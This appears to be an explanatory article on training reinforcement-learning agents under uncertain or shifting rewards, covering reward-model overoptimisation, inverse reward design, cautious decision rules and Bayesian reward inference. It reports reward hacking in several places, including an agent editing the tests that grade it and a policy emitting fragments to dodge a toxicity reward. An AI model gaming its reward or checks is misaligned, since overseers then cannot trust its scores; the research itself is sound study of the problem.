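# Training Agents When the Reward Is Uncertain or Shifting

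## What it means for a reward to be uncertain or to shift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives when it acts. A programmer may write a formula for this number, or a second program may learn to produce it from human judgements, but either way the result is a guess at what people want. As the agent gets better at earning the reward, it also gets better at finding where the guess is wrong. What people want may change during training as well.

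One approach is to treat the reward as unsettled. The agent, or the people who train it, can consider several candidate rewards, act cautiously where the candidates conflict, ask a person, or watch for signs that the reward has changed. Each of these methods would do some of the work that a human overseer would otherwise do. How much depends a good deal on the kind of uncertainty.

### Agents, policies and returns

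The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a distribution of starting states, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the history before them. A policy assigns a probability to each action in every state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and the discounted sum of the rewards along it is the return. In the textbook version, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. For a language model, the usual simplification is to treat the prompt as the state, the whole response as the action, and a single score as the return.

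*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that this setting does not specify where the reward comes from. The paper distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which the agent trains on. The agent usually has access only to the proxy.

The true reward can be "uncertain" in several senses, and a remedy for one may be useless for another. The mildest is noise, where the signal varies around a fixed correct value. Human raters who compare two responses typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time, according to earlier studies cited in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which imitates this disagreement by mislabelling a quarter of its simulated data. If the errors are random, more data averages them out.

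When the reward is fixed but unknown, more data of the same kind does not help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer who designs a robot's reward with only grass and dirt paths in mind. A reward with a penalty for driving over lava leads to the same behaviour on grass and dirt as a reward without one, so no number of further runs there could show which is correct. Each is a reward hypothesis, a candidate for the true reward that fits the evidence so far. A reward posterior is a probability distribution over such candidates.

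A reward can also change over time, as when users' tastes shift or a developer replaces the scoring program halfway through training. Researchers call such a reward nonstationary. Old evidence is then misleading as well as incomplete, and an agent that has grown confident may do worse than one that is still unsure. Finally, the agent's own actions can change the reward, as when a coding agent edits the tests that grade it. The agent then cannot assume that its data about the reward are accurate, because it helped produce them.

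### Reward models and the ways they fail

Most of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a common way of training language models to follow instructions. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score, so that differences in score predict the choices. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response y to response z is

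1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

A one-point lead in score means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a three-point lead means a 95% chance. The formula uses only differences in score, so the zero point is arbitrary, which will cause a problem discussed below.

The developers next train the policy to earn high scores from the reward model, which now serves as the proxy reward. They normally subtract a KL penalty from the score to keep the policy from producing strange text. The penalty on a response y is β log(π(y) / π₀(y)), where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base policy where training started, and β sets the penalty's strength. If training has made a response a hundred times as likely, the penalty is about 4.6β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

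Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and requires no further training. The base policy writes n responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The resulting policy's KL divergence from the base policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, so a thousand samples correspond to about 6 nats and sixty thousand to about 10.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers also get rewards from AI judges, which replace human raters, and from automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code or answer keys for mathematics. These are all proxies for the true reward. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a sound proof and to a lucky guess with made-up steps. Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, occurs when training raises the proxy reward but leaves the true reward unchanged or lowers it.

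OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case in unusual detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and later models used it even more. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets in the company's audit, that reward scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Although the reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt, and OpenAI also found outputs full of creatures in the example responses used to train GPT-5.5. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5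 had started training before the company found the cause, and it also overused the word.

The stakes were trivial, and the account comes from OpenAI itself. The case is useful mainly for showing how the fault was found. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include the word in their check. OpenAI says that no sharp drop in evaluation scores or spike in a training metric pointed to the problem.

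Experimenters can measure the gap between observed and intended reward more cleanly in small artificial worlds, because they write both rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text-based grid puzzles with one reward that the agent observes and a hidden one that scores what the designer intended. In a puzzle with a hazardous short cut and a supervisor who is sometimes absent, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. The gap widened when the researchers trained smaller models directly on the observed reward. In the paper's most vivid example, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells of a race track to collect the same reward repeatedly. This is better described as poor play than as reward hacking, because the model averaged only 9.43 on the observed reward, while another model that drove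 proper laps earned 24.07.

Flawed proxies don't always lead to disaster, either. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated thousands of small decision processes, paired each true reward with proxies at various distances from it, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The proxies were random blends, so that figure is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed reward fails. But the experiments do show that the effect can occur without language models or neural networks.

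### The gold-model test

Measuring reward hacking with human raters is expensive because they have to keep judging outputs throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a large reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of the true reward, and most later work has copied this method. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy while tracking the policy's gold score. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons and held back 10% for validation.

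The gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each set-up (β here has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose this formula from data up to a thousand samples and then checked it at sixty thousand, so it passed a real test of prediction. Larger proxies and more comparisons softened the fall. Below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

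At a given distance from the base policy, the KL penalty raised the attainable proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how far a policy may safely move for a given amount of preference data. In their theoretical model the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can gain more than

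σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past the point where K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation has no information left to exploit, and whatever it adds to the proxy score is error. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, which is slow: with p set to 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about a quarter.

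The assumption that rewards are independent is strong, because it means that comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models are useful because they generalise. The predicted shape still fitted the experiments closely (R² between 97% and 99%) and held when the labels were noisy. This agrees with the theory, in which random label noise changes the law's constants but not its form.

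The gold-model test measures how well a policy trained on the proxy scores on the gold model, which may differ from how much people would like the result. The gold model is another neural network with a similar training history, so the two models may share weaknesses that a person would not have.

### Why an average over rewards is not caution

If an agent simply maximises expected return and can learn nothing more about the reward, having a reward posterior instead of a single reward does not make it behave more carefully.

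The proof takes a few lines. For a policy π, let η(s, a) be the expected number of times that π takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted by γ. The expected return of π under a reward R is then

J(π, R) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a),

with the sum running over all states and actions. This is the same total as before, grouped by state and action instead of by time. The quantity η, which Karwowski and colleagues call the occupancy measure, depends on the policy and on the world but not on the reward. Now let the hypotheses R₁, R₂, … have probabilities p₁, p₂, …. Averaging over them gives

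Σᵢ pᵢ J(π, Rᵢ) = Σ η(s, a) [Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(s, a)] = J(π, R̄),

where R̄ is the average reward. The two sides agree for every policy, so the same policy comes out best. An agent with a rich posterior and an agent that is certain of R̄ act identically.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also observe that, in their own method, an agent that maximises expected reward discards the uncertainty the method computed. Adding a KL penalty does not change this, because the penalty does not contain the reward. Averaging the scores of several reward models also discards the uncertainty, so it is not a safeguard by itself.

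The proof assumes that η is the same under every hypothesis and that the agent optimises only the average. The first assumption fails if the agent can gather evidence about the reward as it acts, because its later behaviour then depends on which hypothesis is true. Uncertainty about the reward can therefore change behaviour through caution (using a decision rule other than the plain average), further learning, or deference (leaving a choice to somebody who knows more).

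### Four decision rules

Different forms of caution lead to different choices, even in tiny problems. For example, an agent might have three reward hypotheses, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and three policies to choose from. Policy A is ambitious and does terribly if the least likely hypothesis is true, B is moderate, and C effectively does nothing.

| Policy | Return if hypothesis 1 (0.6) | Return if hypothesis 2 (0.3) | Return if hypothesis 3 (0.1) | Expectation | Worst case | Maximum regret | CVaR, worst 40% |
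|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −40 | **5** | −40 | 40 | −2.5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | −8 | 4.6 | −8 | **8** | **2.5** |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 10 | 0 |

The expected return weights each possible return by its probability, and A's is the highest by a narrow margin. The worst-case rule, also known as maxmin, selects the policy whose lowest return is highest, regardless of the probabilities, which here means doing nothing.

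Minimax regret picks the decision whose largest regret across the hypotheses is smallest. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines the regret of a decision, under a given utility function, as the utility of the best available decision minus the utility of the one taken. Under hypothesis 3 the best policy is C, with a return of 0, so A has a regret of 40 and B has a regret of 8. Under the other two hypotheses A is best and C has a regret of 10. B's regret is never more than 8, so the rule picks B. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the rule to sequential problems and describes it as a game in which the decision maker picks a policy and an adversary then picks the reward that gives that policy the most regret. The paper credits the criterion to the statistician Savage, who suggested it without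 endorsing it.

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, sits between expectation and the worst case. It is the average return over a stated worst fraction of the probability. For A the worst 40% consists of the 10% chance of −40 and a 30% chance of 10, which gives (−4 + 3)/0.4 = −2.5. For B the same sum gives 2.5. When the hypotheses form a short list, the cut can fall in the middle of one of them, and Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore use a formula that works for any distribution:

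CVaR = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }.

X is the return, σ is now a threshold to search over, and 1 − α is the worst fraction, so α = 0.6 for the worst 40%. For B, the maximum is at σ = 6, where the formula gives 6 − 1.4/0.4 = 2.5. Javed and colleagues prefer CVaR because the worst-case rule can be far too pessimistic, and they train policies on a weighted mixture of CVaR and expectation.

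These results depend on the choice of CVaR fraction, zero point and units. C wins if the CVaR fraction is below about 23%, B wins between there and 90%, and A wins above 90%. Adding 50 to every return under hypothesis 3 leaves the differences between policies under that hypothesis unchanged, so expectation and minimax regret give the same answers as before, but the worst-case rule switches from C to A and CVaR switches from B to A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this sensitivity in their planner and dealt with it by measuring each hypothesis against a common reference, such as the value of the starting state. Units affect even expectation, because the posterior assigns probabilities to rewards but does not put them on a common scale. If a point under hypothesis 3 were worth 1.2 points under the others, A's expected return would drop to 4.2 and B's to 4.44, and B would win.

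### What a substitute for oversight would have to do

A human overseeing a training run can help in at least three ways: by preventing the agent from exploiting a faulty reward, by raising an alarm when the reward can no longer be trusted, and by taking over a decision that the agent should not make alone. A method that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others.

To prevent exploitation, a method has to steer the agent away from the bad policy before the agent settles on it. Minimax regret does this in the example by moving the agent from A to B, but only because hypothesis 3 is on the list. If the designer had never thought of it, A would earn 10 under every remaining hypothesis, and all four rules would choose A. Caution also forfeits reward when the feared hypothesis is false. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot that avoids all unfamiliar ground will avoid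 a pot of gold as well as lava.

An alarm must be based on a measurable quantity that changes when the proxy and the true reward diverge, and training must produce that quantity without access to the true reward. The proxy score can't be used, because in the gold-model test it keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall. An alarm does not have to improve the policy, but to be useful it must go off early enough for people to act on it, and rarely enough when nothing is wrong that they still respond.

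An agent can hand a decision to a person only if it can stop and ask, it gains by asking, and the person knows the answer. Suppose the agent in the example can first ask whether hypothesis 3 is true. It then chooses C if the answer is yes and A if it is no, which raises its expected reward from 5 to 9. A reliable answer is therefore worth up to 4 points to this agent, but it would be worth nothing to an agent certain of the average reward. If the person is wrong one time in five, the value of asking drops to about 1.8 points.

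## Inferring the intended reward from a written one or from demonstrations

An agent's first evidence for forming a reward posterior is often the reward that someone wrote for it. Designers usually adjust a written reward until the agent behaves well in the environments they have in mind, so the final version is good evidence of what they want in those environments but poor evidence of what they want elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based inverse reward design (IRD) on this observation. IRD infers a distribution over true rewards from the written proxy and the environment the designer wrote it for.

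### How a written reward becomes evidence

IRD assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. A list of weights w then defines a reward, and a trajectory with feature counts φ earns w·φ. Let w̃ be the weights of the designer's proxy, and let φ̃ be the average feature counts of an agent that optimises this proxy in the design environment M. If the true weights are w*, the probability that the designer writes w̃ is

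P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

The constant β describes how good she is at choosing proxies. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and at high β she nearly always picks one that leads to the best behaviour. The proxy affects this formula only through the behaviour it produces in M. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃′) dw̃′.

P(w) is the prior, and the integral is over every proxy w̃′ the designer could have written, each with its own feature counts φ̃′.

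The inference needs the normalising constant Z(w). Suppose a robot can reach its target over six dirt cells or take a short cut over three grass cells, and the designer can write one of two proxies, one for each route. She writes the one for the long route. Under hypothesis 1 every cell has a reward of −1, and under hypothesis 2 a grass cell has a reward of −4 instead. The long route earns −6 either way, so the numerator alone can't separate the hypotheses. Z(w) also includes the short cut, which earns −3 under the first and −12 under the second. With β = 1, a designer who believed hypothesis 1 would choose the long route only 5% of the time, and one who believed hypothesis 2 would almost always choose it. Starting from even odds, the probability of hypothesis 2 rises to about 95%.

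The reward may also include a weight for lava. If M contains no lava, the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every φ̃′, so the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and Z(w). If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior. Similarly, when two sensors always agree in M, only the sum of their weights affects behaviour, so the proxy provides no evidence about how to divide that sum between them.

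Computing Z(w) exactly would require a separate plan for every proxy that the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One draws a sample of proxies, plans for each and replaces the integral with a sum. The other integrates over trajectories instead of proxies:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β,

where ξ is a trajectory. This constant comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers rewards from demonstrations. With it, the robot in effect works out how it would behave under the proxy in M, pretends that the designer demonstrated that behaviour β times, and infers her reward from the pretended demonstrations.

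### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in grid worlds called Lavaland. The design maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, comparing a planner that takes the proxy reward literally with cautious planners that use each approximation of the IRD posterior.

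In the two easier conditions, the robot has a ready-made feature for each terrain. The first condition includes a lava feature that never occurs in the design map. The second has two sensors with three features each, which agree on all the familiar terrain, but one registers lava as the target and the other registers it as grass. This condition imitates reward hacking, because a proxy reward that relies on the wrong sensor scores lava as if it were the target.

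In the harder conditions, cells have no terrain features and instead produce 50 numbers each, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the cell's terrain. The intended proxy gives +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers implemented it either by fitting a linear reward to 1,000 example readings or by training a classifier for the three known terrains and basing the reward on its output.

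IRD with cautious planning kept the robot off the lava far more reliably than the literal planner did. With the raw readings, IRD did about as well as in the easier conditions, although no feature represented lava. All the methods did worse with the classifier, which had no category for lava and so had a good chance of labeling at least one lava cell as the target. IRD also had to approximate the classifier's nonlinear output with a linear reward.

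In these experiments, the researchers drew the proxy reward at random in the easier conditions and set its values themselves in the harder ones. The results support the inference and the planner, but because no designer wrote a reward, they are not evidence about how real designers make mistakes.

### Why cautious planning needs a baseline

An agent that maximises the average reward under the posterior ignores uncertainty about the reward, so the IRD planner samples sets of weights from the posterior and plans for the worst case among them. It can score each trajectory by its lowest total reward across the samples, or by finding the lowest reward at each step and adding these up. It then chooses the trajectory with the highest score. The second method is more pessimistic because the minimum may come from a different sample at each step.

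The step-by-step version worked substantially better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because they had only a limited number of samples. The step-by-step version can rely on one sample that penalizes lava and another that penalizes a different unfamiliar terrain, while the whole-trajectory version needs a single sample that penalizes both.

Both versions depend on where the zero point lies. Suppose action A earns 10 under one sampled reward and 1 under another, while B earns 3 and 2. If the planner measures rewards relative to B, B scores zero under both samples and A's worst score is −1, so the planner picks B. If it measures them relative to A, B's worst score is −7, so the planner picks A. The planner always picks the baseline unless the alternative is better under every sample.

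Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three baselines. The first assigns zero reward to the starting state, so the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. The second assigns zero reward to the average features from the design environment, so the robot tries to reproduce familiar behaviour. The third subtracts a measure of how much reward is available across all trajectories. The design-environment baseline worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the design maps. The researchers expect the right choice to vary with the situation. They compared the baselines on the side-effect and reward-hacking tasks before running the main experiment, so the planner was already tuned to that kind of problem.

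Choosing a baseline requires a judgement about what is safe. Standing still is safe for a robot in a field but not for a car on a motorway. IRD does not infer this judgement from the proxy, so a person still has to supply it.

### Choosing what to ask the designer

Caution doesn't reduce the robot's uncertainty about lava, so the designer may prefer to reduce it by answering a question. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a flight-booking agent. Its owner, Alice, would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the best flight available, a $7 nonstop, and never notices that the reward includes no penalty for overnight flights. The agent later books one because it is cheap.

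The active method offers her a choice between two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, but her choice reveals the missing preference. Ordinary IRD reveals only which behaviour she considers best in the design environment, while a series of choices between a few rewards can show how she ranks the rest.

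The method picks the menu with the highest expected information gain:

H[answer] − E[H[answer | r]].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the expectation is taken over the current posterior for the true reward r. The first term is high when the agent can't predict Alice's answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew her true reward, so the method avoids questions about near-ties that she would settle by chance. Small menus also reduce the computation, because the normalising constant sums only over the rewards on the menu.

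Mindermann and colleagues tested this on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each and on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 hot or cold objects. In one comparison, after as few as five questions, even small, randomly chosen menus led to better decisions in new environments than full IRD did. Choosing menus for their information gain helped further. But a program answered the questions, using the same likelihood and the same β as the inference. The lava problem also remains, because no menu can reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the environment.

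*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses the lava problem by asking the designer about batches of new environments as the agent encounters them, while the agent plans cautiously. In 12-by-12 grid worlds, the single-environment method came close to the best policy after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward. The batch method identified it after 30 posterior updates in its basic form, and after 10 with batches of ten environments. Liampas counts those 10 updates as a single question, but the designer must give ten answers, one for each environment. When Liampas tried using one answer per batch, the posterior never converged on a reward.

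In another test, Liampas introduced features gradually, and the method needed about 40 updates. While uncertainty about the reward was still high, the cautious planner's trajectories had roughly half the reward variance of the ordinary planner's. They also earned less reward, because the agent sometimes stayed near the start instead of taking a fairly safe route to a large reward. The designer's answers were simulated in this test too. Active methods can learn more from each of a designer's answers, but the designer still has to judge behaviour in each new kind of environment.

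### Learning from demonstrations

When nobody has written a reward, an agent can infer one from an expert's behaviour. This is inverse reinforcement learning, and the Bayesian version returns a posterior instead of a single best guess. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the Bayesian version to work by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007. The standard likelihood of a set of demonstrations D is

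P(D | r) = ∏ exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)),

where the product runs over the expert's state–action pairs and the sum over the actions available in each state. Q*(s, a) is the expected return, under reward r, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. With β = 1 and two available actions, an expert takes the better one 88% of the time if it is worth two points more. The difficulty is again computational, because each candidate reward has its own Q*, and finding it means solving a reinforcement learning problem.

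Javed and colleagues start from a posterior of this kind and train a cautious policy on it. Their method, PG-BROIL, extends an earlier one called BROIL, which works only in small worlds with known dynamics. Both maximise

λ E[v(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[v(π, R)],

where v(π, R) is the policy's expected return under a reward R drawn from the posterior. At λ = 1 this is ordinary training on the average reward, and at λ = 0 only the worst fraction 1 − α matters. One variant replaces the return with v(π, R) − v(π_E, R), where π_E is the expert's policy, and so uses the expert as the baseline.

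Policy-gradient training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the policy's average. This difference is the action's advantage. With several reward hypotheses, PG-BROIL computes an advantage Aᵢ under each and adjusts the action's probability according to

Σᵢ pᵢ Aᵢ [λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) · 1(vᵢ ≤ σ*)].

Here pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i, and vᵢ is the policy's current return under it. The indicator 1(vᵢ ≤ σ*) is one if vᵢ is at or below σ*, and zero otherwise. The threshold σ* is the value of σ that maximises the CVaR formula, and the algorithm finds it by trying each vᵢ. Rescoring every trajectory under every hypothesis takes more computation but no more experience in the environment.

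With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, a hypothesis under which the policy does badly has a multiplier of 4.8, and any other has 0.8. As λ approaches zero, the second multiplier vanishes, so a small change in the policy can determine whether a hypothesis counts at all. Javed and colleagues suspect that this caused the unstable training they saw near λ = 0. In a navigation task where crossing a grey region was worth 5 points on average but had a 5% chance of losing 500, the policy at λ = 0 did worse than the one at λ = 0.2 on both expected return and CVaR. Otherwise the trade-off worked as intended, with the robot driving straight through the region at high λ and almost entirely avoiding it at low λ.

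The most informative comparison is with Bayesian REX, which infers a posterior over reward functions from preferences between demonstrations and then trains on the average reward. PG-BROIL used the same posterior, so the two methods differ only in how they use it.

| Task and measure | Average reward (Bayesian REX) | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|
| Litter robot: pieces collected | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 8.4 ± 0.5 |
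| Litter robot: steps in forbidden area | 1.2 ± 1.7 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Robot arm: steps in uncertain area | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |
| Robot arm: steps on target | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

The litter robot learned from only three preferences between pairs of demonstrations. Being in the permitted area correlated with being preferred, so the average reward function gave it about as much weight as picking up litter, and the robot could earn a high reward without picking up litter. But many hypotheses in the posterior gave the permitted area a negative weight, and PG-BROIL could do well under those only by collecting litter. For the robot arm, no demonstration entered the uncertain area, and the area's weight could be anywhere from −1 to +1. The average happened to be positive, so the arm trained with Bayesian REX entered the area. In a third task, the Atari game *Boxing*, PG-BROIL averaged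 23.9 points, and no other method averaged more than 1.7.

These gains are large, but the tasks were small, with only two or three reward features, and the researchers had chosen features that could express the right answer. For the litter robot and *Boxing*, they also reported results for the best value of λ, which a developer could not pick this way without the true reward. The arm results are averages over three training runs that varied very widely, so the difference in time on target means little.

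### When the true reward is not among the hypotheses

A posterior only compares hypotheses, so it can become very narrow even if all of them are wrong. Suppose a person takes the left of two routes 60% of the time, and an agent has two hypotheses, one predicting 80% and the other 20%. After 60 left turns in 100 choices, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis are 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. A check that flags only wide posteriors would miss the problem, but comparing the predicted 80% with the observed 60% would easily reveal it.

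Mindermann and colleagues observed the same effect in their experiments. When the true reward depended on products of features but the inference allowed only weighted sums, the posterior had low entropy, yet the agent still had high regret in new environments. With a richer set of hypotheses, the agent could learn the more complicated reward from questions about simple linear rewards, so the questions did not cause the failure.

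*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies this failure in a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. A person may push the arm away to make it keep its distance from her. If none of the robot's hypotheses includes that distance, a standard update changes some other part of the objective, and the robot learns something she did not intend. With the paper's method, the robot estimates how relevant each push is to its hypotheses and learns less from pushes that fit none of them. This reduced unintended learning in a user study. But a robot that ignores the push also doesn't learn to keep its distance, so the person has to keep correcting it or give it hypotheses that include distance.

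The choice of features can also exclude the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a Lavaland in which the robot sees each terrain only as red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of three colours can't assign separate values to four terrains, so probably no hypothesis comes close to the true reward. IRD can handle a forgotten penalty for lava only if some combination of its features responds to lava.

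Rewards can also be inferred without fixing the features in advance. In *GRACE* (2025), language models examine expert demonstrations and write reward functions as computer programs, which an evolutionary search then refines. The paper reports accurate rewards that generalise to held-out data. A program can express much more than a weighted sum of features, and people can read it. But searching for programs that fit the demonstrations doesn't produce a posterior, so it doesn't show how many other programs would fit equally well.

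### When the model of the person is wrong

Inference also depends on assumptions about how people turn their goals into behaviour. Somebody who always takes the best action under a reward behaves exactly like somebody who always takes the worst action under the negative of that reward, so observing more behaviour cannot distinguish them. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations does not solve this problem in general.

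Less extreme errors matter too. In the example with the dirt path and the grass short cut, the designer's choice gave hypothesis 2 a probability of 95%, assuming β = 1. If she was careless and her actual β was 0.1, the probability should be only 60%. An agent becomes too confident if it overrates the designer's skill and asks unnecessary questions if it underrates it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their model does not allow for systematic errors, such as repeatedly forgetting the same kind of hazard.

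*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person's behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In the paper's experiments, however, which cover several human biases and environments, the reward error fell consistently as the model came closer to real behaviour. The proof describes a worst case, and ordinary tasks may be far from it, but an agent that searches hard for high reward may also find unusual cases.

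*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a formal guarantee under stronger assumptions. It considers a set of likely rewards, such as those that are zero almost everywhere, and assumes that any reward in the set that reproduces the observed behaviour under the assumed model is equivalent to the true one for the purpose at hand. If the learning algorithm returns such a reward whenever the set contains one, it recovers an equivalent of the true reward with at least the probability that the true reward is in the set. The main difficulty is that checking the equivalence assumption requires knowing how people really behave.

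*Supervised Reward Inference* suggests a more practical approach, which is to collect behaviour on tasks where the reward is known or where people can label it, and train a model to predict the reward from the behaviour. The model learns from data how people's behaviour relates to the reward, instead of relying on an assumption about it. This also reintroduces human judgement, because somebody has to provide the labels.

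### Bayesian inference for larger models

Most of these experiments use grids or a handful of features. Bajgar and colleagues make Bayesian inference cheaper by reversing the usual order. Finding Q* from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, but finding the reward from Q* takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)].

The expectation is over the next state s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Their method trains a neural network to represent a distribution over Q* and derives the reward posterior from it. The distribution is Gaussian, but the maximum of several Gaussian quantities is not, so the method approximates the maximum by combining the actions' values two at a time. The researchers tested it on grid worlds, a lunar-landing simulation, highway driving and two Atari games, and say it is the first Bayesian method of this kind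 to learn from raw pixels. They warn that training shapes the posterior only where there are data, and recommend adding states from outside the expert's demonstrations, where an agent that strays from the expert's path most needs reliable uncertainty estimates.

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) brings related ideas to language models by building on AVRIL, a 2021 method that trains one network to give a distribution over rewards and another to give a single estimate of the Q-values. *X-KD* (2026), a paper on training one language model from another, explains that AVRIL's likelihood does not depend on the reward, so an extra term has to keep the two networks consistent. Bajgar and colleagues object that tying the rewards to a single set of Q-values makes the posterior much too narrow. This is a serious defect in an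 agent that is supposed to recognize when it is uncertain.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reward posterior can help people check what a language model learned in training. They used models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they trained less toxic versions by RLHF, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward, then tried to recover that reward by comparing outputs from before and after training. They modeled the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features taken from the language model, with a Gaussian posterior for each weight, and updated the posteriors in five rounds, each with new data.

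A policy trained on the posterior's mean after the first round hacked the reward by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words. After later rounds, the outputs were fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original classifier. Because training used only the mean, the posterior's width did not restrain the policy in the first round. The developers could only have used it as a sign to gather more data before training.

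It is harder to say how narrow the posterior should be before training. With a 1-billion-parameter model, five rounds of updating gave a far narrower posterior than a single round, but accuracy at predicting which output came from the detoxified model was about 75% either way. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior however the same data were split into rounds, so any narrowing beyond what additional data justify comes from the approximation.

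The posterior was more useful for spotting unusual inputs. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the variance of the inferred reward scored 0.86–0.88, compared with 0.63–0.70 for its mean and at most 0.58 for the toxicity classifier. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with an output's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the set-up. With independent weights, the variance of an output's reward is

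Σⱼ σⱼ² φⱼ²,

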